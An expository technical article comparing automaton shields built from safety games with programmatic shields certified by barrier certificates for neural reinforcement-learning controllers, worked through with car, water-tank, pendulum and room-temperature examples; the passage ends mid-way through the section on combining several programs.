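# Programmatic shields and automaton shields for neural control policies: a comparison

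## What is a shield, and what do the two kinds have in common?

A shield is a small component between a learned controller and the system it controls. It blocks or replaces any action after which safety could no longer be assured. The learned controller, or policy, is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This training can produce excellent behaviour on average, but it doesn't prove that, for example, a drone will never hit a building, so the shield supplies that proof.

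The two kinds of shield come from different branches of computer science. An automaton shield is a finite-state machine that a synthesis tool extracts from the solution of a two-player game. A programmatic shield is a short program over real-valued states, together with a mathematical certificate that the program on its own keeps the system safe.

### The control loop, and why proofs about networks are hard

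At each time step, the policy $\pi$ receives the state $s$ of the system and returns an action $a = \pi(s)$. The system holds that action until the next step, when its state is $s' = f(s, a, d)$, where $f$ describes the physics and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill et al., 2019) uses an inverted pendulum as its running example. The state is a pair of real numbers (angle and angular velocity), the action is a single real number for the push applied to bring the pendulum back towards upright, and each step lasts a hundredth of a second.

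Verifying the policy directly requires proving that no run of this loop ever reaches an unsafe state. The usual method is reachability analysis. A verifier computes where the network and the dynamics take a whole set of states in one step, encloses the result in a slightly larger shape that a computer can store, and repeats the process. The extra states added by these shapes can accumulate from step to step. A proof for unlimited time also requires the computation to reach a point where the states reachable at the next step all lie within the set reachable at the current one. Zhu and colleagues found the neural-network verifiers available in 2019 ineffective for this.

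Verification is still difficult. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) report in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no entrant in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of such verifiers, could certify the full set of starting states of a docking benchmark, even though the specification covers only 40 steps. Their own method certified controllers on a larger starting region, through more than 850 steps. But those controllers output a constant action on each cell of a finite partition of the state space, so the verifier never has to approximate a neural network. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having an ordinary neural network in the loop. But some difficulty would remain without the network, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching).

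A shield avoids the problem because the proof covers the shield instead of the policy. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) argued for this approach in digital hardware, where engineers would certify the shield, or the procedure that generates it, rather than a complex design. Their shield works with any design, even a third-party block whose source code nobody can inspect. Similarly, engineers can retrain or replace a neural policy without redoing the proof, as long as the system and the safety requirement stay the same.

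Designers keep the network even when they have a verified program because the network performs better. On the cart-pole benchmark (a pole balanced on a moving cart), Zhu and colleagues found that the system took about 681 steps on average to settle with the shielded network and about 1,913 with the program alone. The shield also rarely has to intervene. On a pendulum that had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, the unshielded network entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs. The shield prevented all of these violations and overrode 414 of five million decisions. These results come from simulations, so they don't show how well the equations match a real pendulum.

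### Before the choice or after it

A designer can place the shield before or after the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both arrangements. In preemptive shielding, the shield computes a list of safe actions at every step, and the policy picks from that list. In post-posed shielding, the policy picks freely, and the shield replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

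Both arrangements give the same safety guarantee, so the choice between them depends mostly on how the policy is trained. A list helps only if the learning algorithm can take a mask of forbidden actions as input. Some popular algorithms have versions that can, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*. Correcting an action after the policy chooses it works with any policy, including one that is already trained.

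During training, though, when the shield replaces the policy's action, it is unclear whether the original action or its replacement should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward its replacement earned. Under either rule, the trained policy may still pick unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. There is little evidence on whether a policy learns better when the shield masks unsafe actions beforehand or replaces them afterward. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacement did better, but the survey calls for more experiments.

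Automaton shields work with a finite set of actions. They can either list the safe actions before the policy chooses or correct its choice afterward. The programmatic shield of Zhu and colleagues works with a continuous range of forces, which cannot be listed individually, and it corrects the policy's choice afterward.

### Safety properties, and the car that brakes too late

Shields enforce safety properties. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can make the run satisfy the requirement. "The water tank never holds less than one litre" is a safety property, and so is "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight rules out a later arrival.

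The rule about the water level is an invariance property, meaning that the state must never enter a given unsafe set. Checking it requires only the present state, whereas the valve rule also depends on the past. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A memoryless circuit can ensure that the two roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, but it cannot ensure that green passes from one road to the other only through a phase with both lights red, since that depends on which road had green last. For this rule they use a safety automaton, a finite machine that tracks the run and moves to an error state at the first violation. Once the automaton's current state counts as part of the system's state, the rule about history also becomes an invariance property, with the error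 state as the unsafe set, so the same theory of unsafe sets covers both cases.

A shield must check more than whether the next state is unsafe, because a safe state can still make a later crash unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the brakes can reduce the car's speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car then needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at a speed of 20. Suppose it is 30 metres from the edge at that speed, with a controller that acts every half second. The present state is safe, and so is the next one whatever the controller does, because the car covers only about ten metres in between. A one-step check would therefore allow full throttle. But even with full braking from the 30-metre mark, the car would go over the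 edge at 10 metres per second.

The shield therefore has to keep the car out of the hopeless states as well as out of the ravine. The states from which the brakes can still save it are

$$W = \{(x, v) : v^2 \le 10x\}.$$

At 50 metres and speed 20, the car is in $W$ because $v^2 = 400$ is less than $10x = 500$. Coasting for half a second takes it to 40 metres, on the boundary of $W$, and the shield allows that. Coasting for another half second would take it to 30 metres, outside $W$, so the shield brakes instead. Full braking keeps $v^2 - 10x$ constant, so a car in $W$ that brakes stays in $W$ until it stops.

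### The set that both kinds store

The set $W$ in the example is a controlled invariant set. This is a set of safe states in each of which some action keeps every possible next state inside the set:

$$\text{for every } s \in W \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } f(s,a,d) \in W \text{ for every disturbance } d.$$

For a physical system, the path between two control instants must also avoid the unsafe states. The union of controlled invariant sets is again controlled invariant, so there is a single largest one (*Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, 2020). For the systems in that paper, disturbances can force the system from any state outside this largest set into the unsafe set within finitely many steps, whatever the controller does.

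The largest controlled invariant set has different names in different fields. Kresse and colleagues note that it is the "viability kernel" in viability theory and the winning region of a safety game, meaning the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a study of autonomous driving, describes the game as one in which one player picks the control input and the other picks the disturbance. It then uses the set to supervise an existing controller, and this supervisor is a shield, although the paper doesn't call it one.

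Both kinds of shield store such a set $W$ and apply the same rule to it. If every possible next state under the policy's action lies in $W$, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a reserve action that keeps the next state in $W$. The safety proof is a short induction that does not depend on the network. The system starts in $W$, every step ends in $W$ whether the policy or the shield chose the action, and $W$ contains no unsafe state.

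The resemblance is plain in the original algorithms. In the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game is in some state $g$, the latest observation is $l$, and the policy has picked $a$. The shield outputs

$$a \ \text{ if } \delta(g,l,a) \in W, \qquad \text{otherwise a fixed } a' \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a') \in W,$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state. A suitable $a'$ exists everywhere in the winning region, so the shield never runs out of moves. Zhu and colleagues predict the next state $s'$ under the network's action and output

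$$\pi(s) \ \text{ if } s' \text{ satisfies } \varphi, \qquad \text{otherwise } P(s).$$

Here $P$ is the fallback program, and $\varphi$ is its inductive invariant: a set that contains the initial states, excludes the unsafe ones and is never left while $P$ is in control. (Their pseudocode predicts one next state. Under disturbances there are many, and the check has to cover them all.)

The two methods differ in how they find $W$ and write it down. A game solver works backwards from the unsafe states of a finite model and returns a set of discrete states. The programmatic method searches for the coefficients of a polynomial that is at most zero exactly on $W$, and for a matching program. In the pendulum example, that program is a single line, $-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$, where $\eta$ is the angle and $\omega$ is the angular velocity.

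The two kinds are mathematically almost the same. An inductive invariant of a program is a controlled invariant set, because the program's own action is always safe. Conversely, fixing one safe action for every state of a winning region makes the region an inductive invariant of the resulting controller. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) gives a definition of winning sets that covers both. A winning set contains the initial states and lies within the safe ones. At least one move must stay in the set when the controller moves, and every move must when the environment does. These are the conditions on an invariant, with the last one split between two players. The definition also allows infinite games and does not require the largest set. For example, if a robot on a line starts between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0, the interval from 0 to 3 is enough.

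The size of $W$ matters in practice, however, because a shield with a small $W$ overrides the policy unnecessarily in some states. The game solver returns the largest set for its model, while the programmatic method returns a set that suits one program. On the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues got an invariant substantially smaller than the region the safety bounds permit. Automaton shields may not always interfere less, though, because the game's finite model must include every behaviour of the real system and usually includes extra ones, which can also shrink $W$.

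### Where the two kinds came from

Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis in 2015 for reactive systems, which must respond to every input immediately. Older enforcement methods could halt a program at the first violation or delay its actions until they were known to be harmless. A reactive system can't stop or wait, so the shield corrects a faulty output in the same time step. Bloem and colleagues computed the shield by solving a game built from the specification alone, with no model of a physical environment. When Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, they added a coarse finite abstraction of how the environment can respond to each action. They needed it to compute, for example, where the car has to start braking. Zhu and colleagues then extended the idea to real-valued states and continuous actions, replacing the game with a search for a program and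 its invariant.

Others reached similar ideas independently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with a related method that uses a theorem prover and applies to continuous systems. It also places shielding within the older theory of supervisory control. Control engineers use the term "safety filters" for a family of methods that Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review in *The Safety Filter*.

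The two kinds of shield do almost the same thing at run time, so a comparison has to focus on other differences. These are the abstraction that makes continuous dynamics tractable, the specifications each kind can enforce, how the required computation grows with the size of the system, and the assumptions behind the guarantee.

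## How is an automaton shield computed from a safety game?

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from two finite automata. One encodes the safety requirement, and the other how the physical system can respond to each action. Combining them gives a game, and a simple deletion procedure finds the states from which the controller can stay safe forever.

The running example is a hot-water storage tank, small enough to solve by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second regardless of the valve setting. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds because rapid switching wears the valve out. Each second, a learned policy decides whether the valve should be open or closed, aiming to save heating energy, which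 depends on the water level in a way not known in advance. The shield can ignore the heating because it doesn't affect safety.

### From a formula to a safety automaton

The requirement starts as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite record of which basic facts hold at each step. The formula $p$ means that the basic fact $p$ holds at the first step, $X p$ ("next") means that it holds one step later, and $G p$ ("globally") means that it holds at every step. Operators can be nested, so if $r$ means "nobody is asking for the printer" and $g$ means "the printer is granted", then $G(r \vee X g)$ means that a grant follows one step after every request.

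Full LTL also has the operators "eventually" and "until", which can express requirements that are not safety properties. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture, use a fragment without them:

$$\varphi ::= \top \mid p \mid \neg p \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid X\varphi \mid G\varphi$$

Here $\top$ is the formula that is always true. Every formula in the fragment is a safety property. Negation may be applied only to basic facts, because the negation of $G p$ is "eventually not $p$", which is not a safety property.

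The tank's requirement is the conjunction of four formulas:

$$G(\text{level} > 0)$$
$$G(\text{level} < 100)$$
$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$
$$G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

The third formula requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps, for three closed seconds in total. The fourth is the same rule for opening. The arrow is an abbreviation ("$a$ implies $b$" means "not $a$, or $b$"), so all four formulas belong to the fragment.

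A translation algorithm then turns the formula into a safety automaton, whose state records what matters about the past. *Model Checking for LTL* (Könighofer, 2025) presents the textbook translation, in which each state stands for a set of subformulas that must hold from that point on. For the tank, the automaton only has to track how long the valve has kept its present setting, which takes six states: open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. If the valve has been open for one second, the action "close" leads to a separate error state. Any level below 1 litre or above 99 also leads there, so the automaton's limits are one litre stricter at each end than the formula's.

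An invariance property needs no memory, so its automaton has a single state besides the error state. More complicated formulas can produce very large automata, which increase the computation the whole method requires.

### A finite model of the tank

The second automaton is the abstraction, which describes the physics. An observer function $f$ maps every real state of the system to one of finitely many labels, and the automaton reads pairs of actions and labels. The automaton must never enter its error state on a run that the real system can produce.

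For the tank, each label is a one-litre band. Band 3, for example, covers levels from 3 up to 4 litres. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each band from 0 to 99. With the valve closed, at most one litre leaves per second, so the level either stays in its band or drops to the one below. With the valve open, the tank gains a net 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) to 2 litres (2 in, 0 out) per second, so from band $k$ the level can reach band $k$, $k+1$ or $k+2$. Any other change, such as a fall from band 50 to band 10 in one second, leads to the abstraction's error state.

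Reinforcement learning normally models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action has a given probability of leading to each next state. The abstraction drops these probabilities. Könighofer describes this step as replacing chance with the choices of an opponent, who wins by reaching an unsafe state. A one-litre drop then counts as possible whether it happens every second or once a year. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this view may be overly conservative, but the resulting guarantee holds for every behaviour the model allows.

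### The product game

A state of the game is a pair $(q, q_M)$, where $q$ is a state of the safety automaton and $q_M$ is a state of the abstraction. The controller picks an action $a$, the environment picks a label $l$, and both automata advance:

$$\delta\big((q, q_M), a, l\big) = \big(\delta_s(q, (a,l)),\ \delta_M(q_M, (a,l))\big).$$

Six valve states and 100 bands give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state for all violations of the requirement and one "paradise state" for all cases where the environment has broken the abstraction, so the game has 602 states.

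The controller wins if the game never leaves the set of safe states

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)),$$

where $Q$ and $Q_M$ are the state sets of the two automata, and $F$ and $F_M$ are those states without the error states. The first part contains the pairs in which the requirement is intact. The second contains the pairs in which the abstraction has been wrong, and the controller wins these by default. Without this rule, the environment could win from anywhere by emptying a half-full tank in one second. The real tank can't do that, but the solver would mark every state as lost, and no shield would exist.

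Bloem and colleagues had used a similar device in their original shields. If a circuit broke a property that the engineers had assumed it satisfied, the shield could do anything from then on, which let the synthesis algorithm find a smaller shield. Alechina and Logan call the rule a "debatable choice". One reason to doubt it is that the guarantee lapses as soon as the real system does something the model excludes.

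The order of moves also matters. In Alshiekh and colleagues' formal definition, the environment picks the label first and the controller then picks an action. But their tank automata pair each action with the level that results from it, which works only if the controller chooses its action first. Otherwise, the controller could observe the level drop from band 3 to band 2 and then choose "open". The abstraction rules out that combination, so the controller would win by default. In Alechina and Logan's lecture, the controller moves first, which avoids the problem.

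### Deleting the lost states

As in the example of the car, staying in $F^g$ for one step is not enough. The solver therefore starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those in which every action gives the environment a way out of the remaining set:

$$Z_0 = F^g,$$
$$Z_{i+1} = \{g \in Z_i : \text{some } a \text{ has } \delta(g,a,l) \in Z_i \text{ for every } l\}.$$

The computation stops when a round removes no states. Every earlier round removes at least one state, as *Adapting Behaviors via Reactive Synthesis* (2021) notes for an iteration of the same form, so the process must end. The remaining set is a fixed point, meaning another round would leave it unchanged.

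Alechina and Logan illustrate this with a game of three states, 0, 1 and 2, where only state 2 is unsafe. The actions are "stay" and "go". The solver begins with the safe states, $\{0, 1\}$. It deletes state 1 because the environment can move the game from there to state 2 after either action. In state 0, "stay" keeps the game in state 0. The winning region is therefore $\{0\}$, and "stay" is the only safe action there. In other games the solver has nothing to delete, as with the traffic-light rules of Bloem and colleagues, where showing red on both roads is always possible and always allowed.

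The fixed point is exactly the winning region. From any remaining state, the controller has an action that keeps the game within the remaining states whatever the environment does, so it can keep the game safe forever. From any deleted state, the environment can force a violation. If the solver deleted the state in the first round, the environment can do this in one step. If the solver deleted it in a later round, the environment can answer every action by moving to a state that is unsafe or that the solver deleted earlier, which leads to a violation after finitely many steps.

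An efficient solver works backwards from the unsafe states. After it deletes a state, it rechecks only that state's predecessors instead of every remaining state, so its running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions in the game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation as growing a set of "dangerous" states, from which the environment can force a violation even if none has happened yet.

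### The tank by hand

Suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds, the level is in band 3, and the policy selects "close". The valve must then stay closed for three seconds. In the worst case, the tank loses a litre each second and the level falls to band 0, which is a violation. From band 4, the level falls no further than band 1 in those three seconds. The valve can then reopen, and the level cannot fall while it is open because at least as much water flows in as out. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres.

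The upper limit works the same way. Once the controller opens a closed valve, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and each second can add two litres. From band 93, the level can rise through bands 95 and 97 to band 99, which again counts as a violation. From band 92, it can rise no higher than band 98 before the controller can close the valve and prevent any further rise. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve once the level has reached 93 litres.

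The solver finds the same limits, although nothing in it is specific to water. Among states with levels between 1 and 99 litres, the first round deletes six in which the valve rule dictates the next action and that action may immediately cause a violation. In one of these, the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is in band 1. The second round deletes three more, including the state in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is in band 2, because the next second may lead to the state just described. The third round deletes nothing, so the total is nine of 588 states.

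| Valve setting so far | Levels already lost | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 1 second | Below 3 litres | Only staying closed |
| Closed for 2 seconds | Below 2 litres | Only staying closed |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | None | Opening below 93 litres; staying closed from 2 litres up |
| Open for 1 second | 95 litres and above | Only staying open |
| Open for 2 seconds | 97 litres and above | Only staying open |
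| Open for 3 seconds or more | None | Closing from 4 litres up; staying open below 97 litres |

The shield must track the valve's history as well as the water level, because the allowed actions can depend on both. At 95 litres, a valve that has been open for three seconds may stay open for another second, but a closed valve must stay closed.

Sometimes the solver deletes every state that meets the requirement. Suppose each valve setting had to last 49 seconds instead of three. When the level is in band 1 and the valve is free to move, closing it could empty the tank and opening it could add 98 litres, so the solver deletes that state. In band 2, opening the valve is just as risky and closing it may lead back to band 1, so the solver deletes that state too. The deletions continue through the higher bands until no states that meet the requirement are left. No shield then exists for this tank,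 and the designer has to relax the requirement or install a different valve.

### Reading off the shield

Once the solver has the winning region $W$, it goes through the region once more and records the safe actions in each state:

$$\text{Safe}(g) = \{a : \delta(g,a,l) \in W \text{ for every label } l\}.$$

The shield is a finite-state machine with the same states and transitions as the game. At each step it reads the executed action and the new label, moves to the next state and looks up the safe actions there. A preemptive shield passes these actions to the policy, and a post-posed shield checks the policy's choice against them. The designer can remove states the shield can never reach.

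The construction of a post-posed shield does not determine which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action, as long as the choice is fixed in advance. They also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their experiments, a robot had to avoid a moving opponent on a 15-by-9 grid. It found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected choices. With a single action, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that the choice of substitute can affect what the policy learns.

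The substitution rule has to stay fixed so that the environment and the shield together still form an MDP. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs then converges with the shield in place. This assumes that the policy's input includes the shield's state as well as the system's. Otherwise, in the tank example, the policy could receive the same input when the shield allows it to close the valve and when the shield does not.

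### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about the shield. The first, correctness, is that the shield always offers at least one action and the system never violates the requirement. The game must start in the winning region, since otherwise no shield exists. From there, the induction given earlier for $W$ shows that the shield never runs out of actions and the game never leaves the region. The region lies inside $F^g$, where either the requirement is intact or the abstraction has been wrong. As long as the real system behaves as the abstraction allows, the second case never occurs, so the requirement holds at every step.

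By the second theorem, minimal interference, the shield forbids an action only if it has to. Suppose the shield forbids action $a$ in some state. By construction, if the controller took $a$, the environment could respond to it and to all later actions so that the requirement is violated within finitely many steps, while staying within the abstraction. The proof builds an artificial MDP that gives equal probability to every next step the abstraction allows. In this MDP, a violation after $a$ has positive probability whatever policy the controller then follows. The MDP is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, so a shield that allowed $a$ would be unsafe in at least one system it is supposed to protect.

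Bloem and colleagues had earlier defined minimal interference by how long a correction lasts. When the design's output makes a violation unavoidable, their shield may deviate from that output for at most $k$ consecutive steps, and the synthesis tool looks for the smallest $k$ that works. This limit matters because a correction leaves the design's intended behavior ambiguous. If both roads show green while the farm road has priority, for example, the intended behavior may have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs show which was intended. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues follow the action that was executed, so this ambiguity does not arise.

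The second theorem compares the shield only with others that must work for every system the abstraction allows. An action the shield forbids is dangerous in at least one such system, but may not be in the real one. Suppose a particular tank's drain never lets out more than half a litre per second. Closing the valve when the tank holds 3 litres would then leave at least 1.5 litres after three seconds, which is safe, but the shield still forbids it.

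Including the slower drain in the abstraction would not help as long as the bands are one litre wide. The level can still drop one band in a second, for example from 3.2 litres (band 3) to 2.7 litres (band 2). The real tank can't drop three bands in three seconds, but the abstraction tracks only the band, so it allows this. With half-litre bands, the limit for closing the valve would fall from 4 litres to 2.5.

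## How is a programmatic shield synthesized and certified?

Zhu and colleagues work directly with the system's real-valued equations, so they need no bands or labels. Their method fits a short program to the behaviour of the trained network and then searches for a polynomial that proves the program safe. If the search fails, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states, and it may produce several programs that together cover all the original starting states.

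### What the designer supplies

The designer supplies a differential equation $\dot s = f(s,a)$ for the system, a set $S_0$ of initial states, a set $S_u$ of unsafe states, the trained network $\pi$ and a sketch of the program. In the basic pendulum example, the angle and the angular velocity both start between −20 and 20 degrees, and a state is unsafe if either reaches 90 degrees in size. The sketch is a linear feedback law with two unknown coefficients:

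$$P_\theta(\eta,\omega) = \theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega.$$

A second sketch, for the invariant, determines which terms the polynomial may contain. For the pendulum, it allows every product of powers of $\eta$ and $\omega$ up to total degree 4, which gives 15 unknown coefficients.

Zhu and colleagues chose such a simple program because they expected that keeping a system safe would require a simpler program than making it perform well. They cite earlier experiments in which a linear policy could make a simulated robot stand up but could not learn an efficient walk.

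The method treats time as a series of short steps, with $s' = s + t\,f(s,a)$ for a step of length $t$. The error in this approximation affects what the proof guarantees. The equations must also be polynomial, so Zhu and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations.

### Fitting the program to the network

The search starts with all coefficients at zero. It runs the program in simulation and compares its action with the network's in every state the program visits. The score of a run is

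$$d(\theta) = \sum_t \begin{cases} -\lVert P_\theta(s_t) - \pi(s_t)\rVert & \text{if } s_t \notin S_u,\\ -M & \text{if } s_t \in S_u,\end{cases}$$

where $M$ is a large constant. A program therefore scores well if it acts like the network and stays out of the unsafe states. The simulation runs the program instead of the network because the program's small errors can lead to states that the network would rarely visit, and the program has to act sensibly there too.

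To improve the score, the search picks a random direction $\delta$, tries the coefficients $\theta + \nu\delta$ and $\theta - \nu\delta$ for a small $\nu$, and moves towards the better of the two:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{d(\theta+\nu\delta) - d(\theta-\nu\delta)}{\nu}\,\delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the size of the move. The search repeats this until the coefficients settle.

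Zhu and colleagues tried training the linear law directly, without the network, on a pendulum whose push had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a suitable law, even after much tuning, whereas imitating the network quickly produced one. They also tried linear-quadratic regulators, a classical design for linear controllers, but these regularly violated the safety constraints because the design ignores unsafe states. This limited evidence suggests that the network is a useful guide even when the final program is very simple.

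The penalty $M$ makes unsafe programs unlikely, but it proves nothing, since the simulations cover only finitely many runs of finite length.

### The barrier conditions

The proof uses a polynomial $E$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$E(s) > 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state } s,$$
$$E(s) \le 0 \quad \text{for every initial state } s,$$
$$E(s') \le E(s) \quad \text{whenever the program takes the system from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

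Such a polynomial is called a barrier certificate, and it proves safety by induction. Any run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the system under the program starts in an initial state, so $E(s_0) \le 0$. If $E(s_k) \le 0$ at some step, then $E(s_{k+1}) \le E(s_k) \le 0$, so $E$ is at most zero at every step. Since $E$ is positive on all unsafe states, the run never reaches one. The set $\varphi = \{s : E(s) \le 0\}$ is therefore an inductive invariant. The proof holds for unlimited time and does not require computing which states the system reaches. If there are disturbances, the no-increase condition must hold for every next state they can cause.

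A made-up example is small enough to check by hand. A room's temperature $T$ starts between 18 and 26 degrees and must stay below 27. At each step, the controller changes the temperature by $a$ degrees, so $T' = T + a$. The program is $a = (22 - T)/2$, which halves the distance to 22 degrees. Take

$$E(T) = (T-22)^2 - 20.$$

Initial temperatures are at most 4 degrees from 22, so $E$ is at most −4 there. Unsafe temperatures are at least 5 degrees from 22, so $E$ is at least 5. Each step cuts the squared distance to a quarter, so $E$ never increases. The invariant is the interval from about 17.5 to 26.5 degrees, so the program keeps the room below 27 degrees forever.

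### Why the no-increase condition is stricter than necessary

The induction would also work with the weaker condition that $E(s') \le 0$ whenever $E(s) \le 0$, which allows $E$ to rise as long as it does not become positive. The no-increase condition forbids any rise, so a run can never get closer to the boundary of the invariant, as measured by $E$, than it was at the start. Kong, He and colleagues (2013) call the no-increase condition very conservative in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*.

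In the room example, the simpler polynomial $E(T) = T - 27$ shows the difference. It is negative on the initial states and positive above 27 degrees (exactly 27 degrees counts as safe for this polynomial). The program never takes the room from 27 degrees or less to more than 27. But $E$ rises from −9 to −7 when the room warms from 18 to 20 degrees, which the no-increase condition forbids. The quadratic polynomial avoids this problem, but a more complicated system may have no suitable polynomial of the chosen degree.

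The advantage of the no-increase condition is convexity. If two polynomials satisfy all three barrier conditions, so does any weighted average of them, and efficient solvers exist for problems of this kind. The weaker condition does not have this property. Suppose the program takes the system from state $p$ to state $q$, and consider two candidate polynomials:

| | Value at $p$ | Value at $q$ | Is $q$ inside whenever $p$ is? |
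|---|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ | −3 | −1 | Yes |
| $E_2$ | 1 | 5 | Yes, because $p$ is outside |
| Average | −1 | 2 | No |

Kong and colleagues found a compromise. They let $E$ rise towards zero, but only at a limited rate. They work in continuous time, and for discrete steps the equivalent condition is

$$E(s') \le \kappa E(s)$$

for a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If $E(s)$ is at most zero, so is $\kappa E(s)$, and therefore so is $E(s')$. The condition is still convex, and with $\kappa = 1/2$ it accepts $T - 27$ for the room. It is stricter than the no-increase condition outside the invariant, though, because $E$ must shrink wherever it is positive. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, extend this to a larger family of convex conditions. They also show how two functions can prove safety together when neither can do so alone. Zhu and colleagues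 use the original no-increase condition.

### Finding the coefficients with sums of squares

The barrier conditions are inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states, so a solver cannot check them one state at a time. Sum-of-squares programming instead looks for an algebraic reason why a polynomial can never be negative. If $p = q_1^2 + \dots + q_m^2$ for some polynomials $q_i$, then $p$ is at least zero everywhere. In the room example, the no-increase condition holds because

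$$E(T) - E(T') = \tfrac{3}{4}(T-22)^2.$$

A computer can search for such expressions by using matrices. As *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) explains, a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $z^\top Q z$, where $z$ is a list of monomials and $Q$ is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that $v^\top Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. For the room, $z = (1, T)$ and

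$$\tfrac{3}{4}(T-22)^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & T\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}363 & -16.5\\ -16.5 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ T\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a real search, the coefficients of $E$ and the entries of $Q$ are both unknown. Matching the two sides term by term gives linear equations in these unknowns. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimization problem. Toolboxes such as *SOSOPT* (2013) set up this program automatically.

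Two of the barrier conditions apply only to part of the state space. Suppose the unsafe states are those where some polynomial $g$ is at least zero. The solver then looks for a second polynomial $\sigma$, itself a sum of squares, such that

$$E - \sigma g - \varepsilon$$

is a sum of squares for some small positive number $\varepsilon$. Wherever $g \ge 0$, this forces $E$ to be at least $\varepsilon$. Elsewhere, $E$ may still be negative. In the room example, $g = T - 27$, and the proof is the identity

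$$E(T) = 10\,(T-27) + (T-27)^2 + 5.$$

The initial states work the same way, since $-E(T) = (T-18)(26-T) + 4$.

The weaker invariance condition is harder to use with the same technique. To prove that $E(s) \le 0$ implies $E(s') \le 0$, the solver would need $\sigma(s)E(s) - E(s')$ to be a sum of squares. Both $\sigma$ and $E$ are unknown, so the equations contain products of unknowns and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Bilinear SOS Representation* (2012) tackles problems of this type. Kong and colleagues' compromise amounts to replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, which removes the products.

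The search can fail even when the program is safe. The proof may need a polynomial of higher degree or one that breaks the no-increase condition, or it may depend on an inequality that is true but cannot be written with sums of squares. When the search succeeds, the polynomial it finds may still slightly violate a condition, because semidefinite solvers round their numbers. Dai and colleagues therefore recheck the result with exact symbolic methods.

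### Combining several programs

When the search for a certificate fails, Zhu and colleagues reduce the set of starting states that the program has to handle. The procedure works as follows:

1. Pick an initial state that no invariant covers yet, and draw a box around it large enough to contain all the initial states.
2. Fit a program for the initial states in the box, and search for a certificate.
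3. If the search fails, halve the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. If it succeeds, store the program $P_i$ with its invariant $\varphi_i$.
5. Check whether the stored invariants cover all the initial states. If not, return to step 1.

A solver for logical formulas over real numbers performs the check in step 5. An uncovered state acts as a counterexample, so the approach is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The procedure may never finish, because the box can keep shrinking around a state for which no program in the sketch works. It finished on all 15 main benchmarks, though. Eleven needed only one program, and none needed more than four.

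The final program checks the invariants in order and uses the program that belongs to the first one containing the current state:

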